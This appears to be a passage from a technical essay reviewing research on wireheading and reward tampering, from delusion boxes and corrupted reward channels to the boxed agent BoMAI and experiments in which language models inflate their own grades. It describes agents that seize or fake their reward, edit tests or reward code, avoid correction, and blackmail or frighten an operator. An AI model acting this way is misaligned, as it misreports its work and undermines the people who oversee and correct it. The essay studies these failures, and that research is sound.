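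Some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent's utility is $1 - 1/t$ if it first presses a button at step $t$, and 0 if it never presses the button. Pressing at step 10 gives a utility of 0.9, and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets 0.

Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous: two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. The button example violates this condition because waiting forever is worth 0, but a history that is identical for a million steps and then includes a press is worth more than 0.999999. They prove that a best policy exists for continuous utility functions. Ordinary discounted reward satisfies the condition because rewards in the distant future hardly count.

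A second problem is that the probabilities AIXI assigns to what happens next can add up to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Under that interpretation, the designers have to assign a utility to each history that ends early. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for interpreting it this way, and suggest that the missing probability could instead represent ignorance about what happens next. They study a cautious agent that assumes the worst possible continuation.

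The choice between the two interpretations can change what the agent does. In one example world, a safe action always earns a reward of 1. A dangerous action earns 2, but half the time the percepts stop before the reward arrives. The agent gives the first reward a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on.

| | Always take the safe action | Always take the dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| Missing probability means death | 1 | 2/3 |
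| Missing probability means ignorance, and the agent assumes the worst | 1 | 4/3 |

An agent that treats the stop as death avoids the dangerous action. The other agent assumes the worst about what follows the stop. It knows that the lowest reward in this world is 1, so it assumes an endless series of ones and takes the dangerous action. If a reward of 0 is possible and no reward is negative, the two interpretations agree. Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and they don't settle which rule is right.

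The theory doesn't specify which utility function designers should choose, and it has no separate term for the state of the floor. It covers utilities like Hibbard's because they use a fixed method to infer the state of the world from the history, which makes them functions of the history too. But it also covers the goal-seeking agent's test, and its theorem guarantees a best policy for both. For the goal-seeking agent, that policy may well be to use the delusion box.

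A designer could define utility on the program $q$ that generates histories, instead of on the histories themselves. The agent would then score everything that happens in each world it considers possible, including what it could not see, so a fake picture would add no utility. But the universal prior includes infinitely many programs that fit the same history, and they may represent the floor in different ways or not at all. The utility function would have to find the floor in all of them. Hibbard's examples involve the same matching problem, but there the function has only one model to search.

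### Any agent can be written as a utility maximiser

Dewey conceded a more basic limit in a longer draft of *Learning What to Value*, which is that observation-utility maximisers as a class have no characteristic behaviour. For any agent $A$, one can define $U$ as 1 for a history in which every action is the one $A$ would have taken, and 0 for any other history. An observation-utility maximiser with this $U$ behaves exactly like $A$. Dewey therefore could not prove anything about the class comparable to the argument that reward-maximisers seize their rewards.

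AIXI is a utility maximiser, since its utility can be written as the sum of the rewards in its history, so an agent isn't safe just because it maximises utility.

The concession is less damaging than it sounds, because the $U$ in this construction just reproduces the agent's behaviour. Nobody would design an agent that way, since they would first need to know what it should do in every situation. A designer who instead starts with a short description of clean floors can predict that the agent will have no use for a reward button. How much else the designer can predict depends on whether the description refers to the floors themselves or only to pictures of them.

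## Can an agent learn from a reward signal that it could corrupt?

A designer who can't write a utility function for clean floors may still recognise a clean floor and press a button to reward the agent. Several researchers have therefore kept the reward but tried to change how the agent uses it. AIXI maximises the reward it receives, but an agent could instead treat each reward as evidence about what its designers want, and maximise that. But an agent that can corrupt its reward can also corrupt this evidence.

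### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that takes a single action, which leads to some state $s$ of the world. A supervisor with a true utility function $u^*$ looks at the state and gives an honest reward, $u^*(s)$. Before the agent sees this reward, it passes through a delusion function $d_s$, which depends on the state:

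$$r = d_s\bigl(u^*(s)\bigr)$$

Normally $d_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. If the agent has tampered with its sensors, $d_s$ might return 1 whatever reward the supervisor gives, or reverse the sign of every reward.

The agent doesn't know $u^*$, and it has two sets of beliefs. The first, $B$, predicts what it will experience: $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of seeing reward $r$ there. The second, $C$, is about the supervisor. It gives each candidate utility function a probability $C(u)$, so $C(r \mid s)$ is the total probability of the candidates that assign the value $r$ to state $s$. When the agent sees a reward of $r$ in $s$, it discards every candidate that assigns $s$ a different value, much as AIXI discards programs. It judges an outcome by what it will believe afterwards. If it sees a reward of $r$ in state $s$,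 it counts the outcome as worth

$$W(s,r) = \sum_u C(u \mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

and the value of an action is the average of this over everything that might follow:

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s)\,W(s,r)$$

This does not change the agent's behaviour, because every surviving candidate assigns the value $r$ to $s$. $W(s,r)$ is therefore always $r$, and the agent maximises the reward it expects to see.

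Suppose a chess agent believes there is a two-thirds chance that its supervisor wants it to win and a one-third chance that its supervisor wants it to lose. A neutral position is worth 0 either way, and a lost game is worth −1 if the supervisor wants a win and 1 if the supervisor wants a loss. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its reward at 1, it will conclude from that reward that the supervisor wanted it to lose, and it will value the lost game at 1.

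### Which actions may the agent consider?

Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting which actions the agent may take. It may take an action only if, in every state $s$ the action might lead to, $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$ for every reward $r$. Here $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability the agent assigns to seeing reward $r$ in state $s$, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability it assigns to an honest supervisor giving that reward.

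| Action | Chance of seeing a reward of 1 | Chance that the honest reward is 1 | Allowed? | $V(a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a neutral position | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lose, and leave the reward alone | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Lose, and reverse the reward | 2/3 | 1/3 | No | 1/3 |
| Lose, and fix the reward at 1 | 1 | 1/3 | No | 1 |

Without the restriction, the agent would choose the last row. With it, the agent avoids losing. Everitt and Hutter prove that for every allowed action the value reduces to

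$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The proof replaces $B(r \mid s)$ with $C(r \mid s)$ in the original formula for $V(a)$. With this change, the agent's later beliefs about the supervisor, averaged over the rewards it might see, equal its present beliefs $C(u)$. The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent can't gain by changing it. The agent can still learn, because any particular reward may change its beliefs a lot.

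The delivery drone's learning rule had to meet the same standard. Here, the agent can check the condition by comparing its own predictions, so the designers don't need a rule that recognises forged messages or a list of the actions that count as tampering. In a toy test with 20 states, a reward-seeking agent always chose a state that fixed its reward at the maximum of 3. The restricted agent took only allowed actions, which under most settings led only to states with uncorrupted rewards.

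The condition doesn't rule out every delusion. Everitt and Hutter list the reversed reward as allowed in their version of the chess example, but with these probabilities it fails their own definition, as the table shows. The reversed reward would pass if the agent thought the two utility functions equally likely. The agent would then have no reason to reverse its reward, but if it did, it would learn the opposite of the truth. Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent won't delude itself without a reason, because tampering usually takes deliberate effort.

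### What the designer has to supply

The designer needs a prior $C(u)$ over utility functions that agrees with the agent's predictions wherever the reward is uncorrupted. Everitt and Hutter suggest putting the agent in a few states known to be free of tampering, noting which rewards it predicts there, and solving for $C(u)$. Each state gives one equation for each possible reward. In the toy test, which had ten utility functions and seven rewards, two well-chosen states were enough. Nobody has shown how to do this for an agent that considers every computable utility function, or how closely the prior would have to match that agent's predictions.

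The candidate utility functions can also include "the supervisor wants the observed reward to be high". This candidate is consistent with every reward the agent could ever see, whether or not the agent has tampered with it, so no experience can refute it. An agent that gave this candidate significant weight would again have a reason to tamper with its reward. The designer must leave it out or hope that its prior weight is small.

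The theorem also covers only one action and one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave the extension to repeated actions as an open problem, although only an agent that acts repeatedly could use what it learns.

### Corruption that nobody chose

Rewards can also go wrong by accident. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the observed reward:

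$$\hat R(s) = C_s\bigl(\dot R(s)\bigr)$$

The agent always knows which state it is in, but it observes only the possibly corrupt reward $\hat R$, not the true reward. Its regret is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows everything about the world from the start.

Suppose the robot can work in the kitchen or stand in the shower.

| | Kitchen | Shower |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.6 | 1 |
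| True reward if the sensor works everywhere | 0.6 | 1 |
| True reward if water short-circuits the sensor | 0.6 | 0 |

The robot sees the same rewards in both worlds, so visiting the rooms can't change how likely it thinks a short circuit is. That estimate comes from its prior. The robot may lose 0.6 per step by staying in the shower, or 0.4 per step by staying in the kitchen. If it cares about true reward, it should choose the kitchen when it thinks a short circuit is more than 40% likely.

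If every kind of corruption is possible, no agent can reliably learn the true reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of any agent is then at least half that of the worst possible agent. For every world there is a mirror world in which each true reward $x$ becomes $1-x$ and the corruption function is changed so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, so if it earns a total true reward of 80 over 100 steps in one, it earns 20 in the other.

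Some assumptions make the problem much easier: at most a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. Even under these assumptions, in some classes of world, an agent that treats its reward as evidence can do almost as badly as one that simply maximises it. After exploring, it settles in the state where the observed reward seems the best sign of a high true reward. In at least one of the worlds that fit everything it has seen, that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward, while another state has a true reward of 1. If 100 states might be corrupt, the agent in that world gets 0.99 less true reward per step than it would in the best state.

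This is a worst case, in which the world is chosen to defeat the agent's prior. The agent still earns at least as much true reward as any other agent would, on average over its own beliefs. But the result undermines the idea that treating reward as evidence is enough, because the agent also needs some way to check that evidence.

### Checking one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it. If a shower corrupts a robot's reward sensor, it corrupts every reading the robot takes there. The robot could avoid this problem by asking someone, while it is in the kitchen, whether it should stand in the shower. Everitt and colleagues use the term decoupled feedback for feedback that lets an agent learn the reward of one state while it is in another.

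They work through a case with two states in which each true reward is 0 or 1 and at most one state is corrupt.

| | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | State 1 gives 0 | State 2 gives 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled feedback | State 1 gives 0, state 2 gives 1 | State 1 gives 0, state 2 gives 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the agent can trust an answer it gets from both states, because that answer would be wrong only if both were corrupt, and the agent knows that at most one is.

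If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward provided it can observe each state either from somewhere known to be safe, such as the laboratory, or from more than $2q$ different states. With ten corrupt states, that means observing each state from at least 21 different states. The agent then takes a majority vote, which gives the true reward because at most $q$ votes can be wrong. In either case, its average regret per step falls to zero over time.

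Whether a teaching method meets this condition depends on where its feedback comes from. Stories can describe almost any situation and reach the agent almost anywhere. A person in the laboratory can carefully evaluate situations the agent has met elsewhere. Learning from what people do is less reliable, because an agent usually sees people act only where it is. Everitt and colleagues construct an example in which such an agent misreads a person's actions in one state, concludes that the person likes that state and stays there permanently.

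The vote works only if the errors depend on where the agent is. If people are wrong about showers, they will give the same wrong answer in every room. The model also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in and that the pattern of corruption never changes. A delusion box breaks both assumptions, because it can fake the agent's surroundings as well as its reward, and it moves with the agent. Everitt and colleagues list the case of an agent that builds such a box around itself as an open question.

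### Choosing at random among good options

If nobody can provide decoupled feedback, the agent can at least optimise less hard. Everitt and colleagues adapt quantilisation, an idea from the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor. The agent explores every state, lists those whose observed reward is above a threshold $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there. Maximising observed reward would lead it to a corrupt state with an inflated reward, but a random choice probably won't if uncorrupted states far outnumber corrupt ones.

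Suppose there are 1,000 states, one of which is corrupt, and that rewards are spread widely enough for at least a tenth of the states to offer 0.9 or more, a fifth to offer 0.8 or more, and so on. With a threshold of 0.968, at least 32 states qualify. The agent has at most a 1 in 32 chance of choosing the corrupt one, so it can expect a true reward of at least $0.968 \times 31/32 \approx 0.94$. For $q$ corrupt states out of $n$, the best threshold is $1-\sqrt{q/n}$, and the regret per step is at most

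$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/n}\right)^2$$

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea in a grid maze with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Goal tiles were worth 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. They compared the random choice with Q-learning, a standard method that learns by trial and error how much reward each action leads to. They also tested a softer version of Q-learning that picks actions at random but favours those that look better. The table shows each method's average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

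| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softer Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents did much better with two or four goals, though individual runs varied widely because each depends on which tile the agent picks. The softer Q-learning shows that randomness alone isn't enough, since it randomises over actions, and many actions can lead to the same corrupt tile.

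The results for one goal tile are odd. No tile shows a reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds select the same two tiles. Each agent should choose the goal half the time and average about 0.45. With 100 runs, chance can't explain averages of 0.133 or 0.049, so the program probably differed from the definition. Everitt and colleagues note that the best threshold varied with the number of goals, but don't say why.

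Quantilisation relies on tampering being rare among the options that look good. Everitt and colleagues think this plausible for wireheading, which may take a very particular sequence of actions. But if faked reward is much higher than honest reward, a high threshold leaves only faked options, so the designers have to set it low enough to include honest ones. They also need to limit how many ways of tampering the agent can find, because if these far outnumber the honest options, the agent will probably tamper.

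### Where can an agent tamper?

The proposals so far treat the reward as a single signal that is either corrupt or not. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates the program that computes the reward, called the reward function, from the information about the world that the program receives. In this account, the agent can tamper with either.

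They analyse both with causal influence diagrams, which show the agent's actions, its rewards and everything relevant in between, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent can have a reward-based reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from one of its actions to one of its rewards. The cleaning robot's diagram has three such chains.

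| Chain of arrows | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Action → floor → reward | Cleans the floor |
| Action → reward function → reward | Rewrites the program that scores floors |
| Action → camera → picture → reward | Hangs a photograph in front of the camera |

A designer wants to keep the first chain and cut the other two. If a chain is missing, the agent has no incentive of that kind, but an agent with the chain does not necessarily have the incentive.

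Everitt and colleagues place the delusion box on the third chain because an agent that builds one around itself and its reward function controls all of the function's input. That fits the goal-seeking agent, whose fixed test is applied to faked input. AIXI's box can also replace the reward function's output, which they count as tampering with the function itself. A designer worried about delusion boxes therefore has to block both chains.

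### Removing the incentive to change the reward function

One example is a small computer game in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly gives reward for rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the mistake. Two switches on the floor also let the agent change what the function rewards. The agent designs differ in which reward function they use to judge plans.

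| Reward function used to judge plans | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Whichever one is in place at the time | Sets both switches to pay, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| The present one, allowing for how later changes will alter its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| The present one, ignoring how later changes will alter its behaviour | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
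| The one the user intends, inferred from the user's corrections | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
| The one the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Collects diamonds |

The agent in the second row resembles the realistic chess player, which protected its utility function even from its designers. The agent in the third row resembles the ignorant chess player, which saw no difference between keeping its goal and changing it. That looked like a defect in the chess player, but it is useful here because it lets people change the agent's goal. To choose between the two agents, designers have to decide whether they are more worried about accidents or about their own mistakes.

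The guarantee for the third agent requires that its reward function affect the world only through its actions. This assumption fails in the simpleton gambit, and also if the agent can win people's cooperation by showing them that it has changed its goals.

The last two agents treat the user's corrections as evidence, like the chess agent in value reinforcement learning. To infer what the user intends, an agent needs to know how likely the user is to make each correction under each possible intention. It never observes the intention, so it can't learn those probabilities from experience, and the designers have to supply them. If the probabilities are wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. An agent can avoid this problem by predicting what the user would have installed if it had followed a safe policy, but it may then ignore a correction that the user makes only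 because of something it actually did.

An agent that aims to learn the user's intention has a reason to seek information about it. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent might interrogate the user by force.

### Removing the incentive to fake the input

Everitt and colleagues offer two ways to remove the agent's incentive to tamper with the camera. One is a reward function that takes the agent's whole history as input and gives reward only if the agent has taken exactly the right actions. Such a function exists for any task that some fixed policy reliably performs, but, as with Dewey's utility function that reproduces a given agent, only a designer who already knew the right actions could write it.

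Another approach is Hibbard's proposal to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its observations. In a second version of the game, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. If the reward function counts diamonds in the camera image, the agent covers the lens with pictures and walks to the goal area. If the function counts the diamonds the agent believes are there, covering the lens doesn't increase its reward.

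This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, which is the matching problem from Hibbard's examples, and if those beliefs contain the right information. When the designers train a model only to predict observations, tracking real diamonds helps it only if they might affect what the agent sees later. In the game they might, because a fifth fake picture clears the lens. If the agent could cover its lens permanently, a model could predict every later image perfectly without representing the diamonds.

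Further training may also change how the agent represents its beliefs. If the same pattern of numbers meant "clean floor" one day and "dirty floor" the next, a fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that ignores such changes when it plans has no incentive to cause or prevent them, but the designers still need to update the reward function.

The designs can be combined so that, under the stated assumptions, an agent has no incentive for either kind of tampering. Everitt and colleagues say that this leaves open how to specify a good reward function. Even without tampering, an agent can do harm by maximising a badly written reward function.

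### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, keep an agent that maximises reward but change what it can gain by taking over. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Time is divided into episodes, and the agent maximises only the reward in the current one. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and every remaining reward in it is 0.

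Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and honest work earns 0.5 per step. The agent could persuade the operator to leave at step 60 and carry out a plan in the outside world. It would then lose the 20 in reward it could have earned over the remaining 40 steps, and by the time the plan had any effect, the rewards it maximizes would already be fixed. Cohen and his co-authors call such an agent unambitious, because power outside the room is of no use to it.

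That is true of the room, but the agent also has to believe it. The operator's rewards are stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after the door opens. The agent might therefore suspect that its real reward is whatever that memory later contains, and try to trick the operator into having it altered. If nobody has ever altered the memory, this theory fits the agent's experience as well as the true one does. Cohen's agent with the camera faced the same ambiguity, which it resolved by putting a piece of paper in front of the camera.

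BoMAI's prior is meant to make the agent favour the harmless theory. Each hypothesis about the world is a program with a small memory it can use during an episode and an unlimited one it can use only between episodes. A program with $\ell$ cells of the small memory gets a weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.01$, ten extra cells divide the weight by $10^{20}$.

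A program has to output an episode's rewards before the episode ends. If it models those rewards as depending on what the operator does after leaving the room, it has to simulate the outside world in the small memory. The true program needs to simulate only the room during the episode, and can update its simulation of the outside world between episodes.

Cohen and colleagues call a hypothesis benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on anything outside the room that the agent's actions in that episode caused. They prove that

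$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\bigl(\text{from some episode on, the agent always plans with a benign hypothesis}\bigr) = 1$$

Designers can therefore make the probability of eventual safety as high as they like by choosing a small enough $\beta$. The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, that nobody tampers with the computer running the algorithm, and that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more of the small memory than the true hypothesis does.

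### How good is the memory assumption?

The argument depends most on the last assumption. In a longer version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked for evidence for it in ten standard test environments for reinforcement learning. For each environment, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median and compared its width with the number of variables in the environment. The widths ranged from 8 to 128 for environments with up to 11 variables, and were 400 and 1,600 for two environments with 24.

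Larger environments did tend to need larger networks, but this does not establish the assumption, which requires that no hypothesis can use less memory than the truth by being cleverly wrong about the source of the reward. Cohen and colleagues present the data only as a sign that the assumption could be tested, and suggest comparing an environment with one that strictly contains it.

### Does the agent stay useful?

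Many safe agents are useless, so Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor. In some episodes the mentor chooses the actions, so the agent doesn't have to try dangerous experiments itself. The probability of such an episode is proportional to the information the agent expects to gain from it, which is the quantity that KL-KSA maximises. The agent's initial uncertainty is finite, so the mentor takes over less and less often.

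The two guarantees trade off against each other because lowering $\beta$ makes the agent safer but raises the bound on how much help it needs. That bound is inversely proportional to the prior weight of the true world, which falls as $\beta$ is lowered. If the true program needs 1,000 more memory cells than the simplest one, changing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the bound by a factor of around $10^{1000}$. The agent might learn much faster than the theorems guarantee.

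They also don't show when the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it will learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, long before it understands the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans there. Mentors could teach it this lesson deliberately. The argument is reasonable, but an agent that starts with a lot of general knowledge might be able to make such plans before it learns that opening the door ends its reward.

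### What can still go wrong inside the room

The theorem concerns the agent's ambition outside the room. A benign hypothesis can still correctly predict that the agent will get the maximum reward if it frightens the operator into typing a 1. If the agent could rewrite its own reward without leaving the room, it would have the same reason as AIXI to do so.

The agent's answers are only as good as the operator's judgement, because it is rewarded for convincing the operator, not for being right. Cohen and colleagues think people could correct this by trial and error, for instance by asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal. They consider blackmail a more serious problem. The agent might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They reply that the agent can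 act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

That reply works for an operator who knows about the threat. It doesn't help one who walks out with a convincing plan for a new medicine and carries it out. The agent has no reason to include anything harmful in the plan, but it also has no reason to avoid doing so unless the operator would notice before the episode ends.

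## Do trained AI systems seize their reward as these agents would?

The agents in these theorems maximise reward or utility by definition. Engineers instead build most of today's AI systems by training a neural network, adjusting it after each reward. This doesn't guarantee that the finished network will pursue reward or even represent it. The theorems apply to a trained system only if training produces something that behaves like a reward-seeking agent.

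### What reward does during training

One of the oldest training methods, REINFORCE, shows the difference. In a situation $s$, the network gives each action $a$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which depends on its adjustable numbers $\theta$. After an action earns reward $R$, the method changes those numbers by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $b$ is roughly the average recent reward and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. An action that earned more than usual becomes more likely in similar situations. The reward only sets the size and direction of this change, and the network, unlike AIXI, may never receive the reward as an input.

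This is the basis of Turner's 2022 argument that reward is not the optimisation target. If a supervisor rewards the cleaning robot for clean floors, training strengthens whatever in the network led to clean floors, such as recognising dirt and fetching a mop. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they were already influencing the robot's actions.

Suppose the robot can clean, for a reward of 0.9, or tape down its reward button, for a reward of 1. AIXI tapes down the button as soon as it is confident that this will work. A network that gives each option a score and chooses between them at random, favouring the higher score, has to try taping first. If it does so with probability $p$, the average push that training gives to the score for taping is proportional to

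$$p\,(1-p)\,(1-0.9)$$

This is 0.025 when $p$ is one half, but about 250,000 times smaller when $p$ is one in a million. If a network never tries the tape, training never reinforces using it.

If the robot later works out what the button does, Turner expects it to leave the button alone. By then the robot cares about cleaning floors, and pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead. Orseau and Ring's self-modifying agent rejected a new utility function for much the same reason.

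Turner answers the common objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the supervisor rewards every clean floor and nothing else, a robot that pursues clean floors gets as much reward as one that pursues reward. Similarly, evolution selected for the spread of genes, but few people try to maximise the number of their descendants.

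### Why training might still produce a reward-seeker

Turner exempted AIXI from the argument, but the pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to a forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*. The reply is most convincing for planners, because a program that predicts the reward of each plan and carries out the best one works much like AIXI, however its designers trained its parts. To seize its reward, such a program still needs a model of the world that includes the reward channel, which a program that models only a chessboard lacks.

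Language models raise another difficulty for the original argument. Before reinforcement learning begins, they are trained on text about reward and about AI systems that cheat to get it. In 2025 Turner admitted overlooking this in 2022. If a model already reasons about reward some of the time, training can strengthen that reasoning, so the $p$ in the example need not start near zero.

The variety of training tasks also matters. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that working out what the grader will reward is a good strategy in almost every training environment. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output. Attention to the grader can earn reward in thousands of kinds of task, while a skill such as cleaning floors earns it in only one.

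I think these replies are strong enough that Turner's argument can't rule out reward-seeking in language models. But they don't show that it will occur, because a model that does each task for its own sake can earn just as much reward.

### What would tell the two views apart?

Good behaviour during training can't settle the dispute, because a model that pursues the task and a model that pursues reward act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Researchers have to find or create cases where the two would act differently. They also have to distinguish three things that people call "reward hacking".

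| Behaviour | Example in a coding task scored by tests |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a poor task specification | The program returns the answers that the tests expect, without calculating them |
| Tampering with how reward is computed | The model edits the tests or the stored score |
| Pursuing reward as an end | The model does whatever it thinks will score well, and loses interest in the tests if they stop counting |

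A model can do either of the first two without having reward itself as a goal. It may have learned a habit that worked, or its goal may be to finish the task by any means.

Turner proposed a demanding test. To pass, a system must choose, more than 70% of the time and in varied settings, to get reward without doing the task rather than do the task without getting reward. It must also try to influence the reward signal itself. This behaviour must come from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations. Turner predicts that nobody will find such a system.

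### Early demonstrations

One of the 2017 gridworlds by Leike and colleagues contains a garden in which the agent earns reward for each tomato that looks watered. If it steps onto a bucket, every tomato looks watered, so it can earn full reward without watering any. The bucket is a small delusion box, although the agent doesn't need a concept of a reward signal to learn that standing there earns reward.

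In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that the models could game, beginning with flattery. They then gave the models access to the code that computed their reward. Some models edited the code without having been trained to do so, but in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. The experiment showed that gaming a task can generalise to tampering. Turner emphasises that the models nearly always left the reward function alone, even though it was obviously open to editing.

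### Models that grade themselves

Many training methods now have a language model evaluate its own work. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) studied what happens when that evaluation also sets the reward.

They begin with a lemma. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that an action $a_w$, available in every situation, always produces an observed reward of 1. Suppose also that working on the task never earns more than $r_{\text{task}}$ per step on average, where $r_{\text{task}} < 1$. Then, for any task action $a$,

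$$Q^*(s, a_w) - Q^*(s, a) \;\ge\; 1 - r_{\text{task}} \;>\; 0$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the discounted reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. If honest work earns at most 0.7, each step of it costs the agent at least 0.3.

This is the delusion-box argument for an agent that is certain of its box. Because $a_w$ is always available, the lemma leaves out a supervisor who might switch the agent off for tampering. It also describes the best policy, which training may not find.

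Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE for 500 rounds. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence news summaries. An automatic measure scored the summaries by comparing them with reference summaries. In one condition, an outside measure set the reward. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the last, the model's grade was its reward.

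When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The average gap between the self-grade and the true score was about 0.92 for summaries but about 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic but still inflated its grades.

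Only part of that inflation came from control over the reward. The models still overrated themselves by about 0.55 when the summary grades had no effect. The remaining 0.37 or so is a better estimate of how much the link to reward added.

In the self-grading condition, the quality of the answer never affected the reward, so training did not push the model towards accurate answers. The model also didn't have to discover a way to tamper with its reward, because every response already included a grade. High grades received above-average reward, so the update rule would have made them more likely whether or not the model had any concept of reward. The experiment is a good reason not to let a model's self-assessment set its reward, but it fits Turner's account of training and the opposite view equally well.

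### An agent that can satisfy its own needs

A designer might hope to discourage tampering by capping the reward it can bring. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this with small agents in grid mazes. In the main maze, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of up to 1.

The agent also had three internal needs: to see new things, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. The agent's total drive $D$ was the sum of the squares of its needs, so it began at $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$, and the internal reward at each step was the fall in $D$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, these rewards add up to

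$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75$$

Some agents had an extra action that tampered with the input to the reward function by resetting all three needs to zero. Tampering alone couldn't raise the total reward above 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each maze and found that an agent could collect at least 1.46, with later rewards discounted slightly, if it reset its needs once or twice and also reached the goal. The best plan was therefore to tamper a little and still do the task.

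The agents learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm related to REINFORCE. The table shows how many training runs produced an agent that reliably solved the maze.

| Maze | No reset action | With the reset action |
|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Key, locked door and ball | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The agents with a reset action kept their needs low but collected only about 0.7 in total in the main maze, less than half of what was available. Their choices there were close to random. They used the reset on between 6% and 27% of steps, compared with 14% for a random agent.

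A reward-seeking agent like those in the theorems would have solved these mazes. PPO's failure supports Turner's point that training on a reward needn't produce a maximiser of it, but it didn't protect the designer, because the agent still didn't do the task. PPO probably failed because the reset removed the small rewards that had guided the agent from key to door. An agent whose needs are already near zero gains almost nothing by picking up a key.

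In one setting of the main maze, agents with no internal reward solved it in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the internal reward raised this to 20, but then adding the reset action lowered it to 1. A penalty of 0.01 per reset raised it only to 3, while a penalty of 0.1 brought it back to 20.

Metoyer also found agents that exploited the reward without tampering. When needs grew quickly in the main maze, as many as 18 of 20 agents ended up repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. This lost them reward, because their other needs kept growing. The habit didn't last in the other maze, where every agent without a reset action eventually solved the task. Nine of Metoyer's 23 preregistered hypotheses failed, including one that this habit would carry over to the other maze.

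### Do language models follow their grader?

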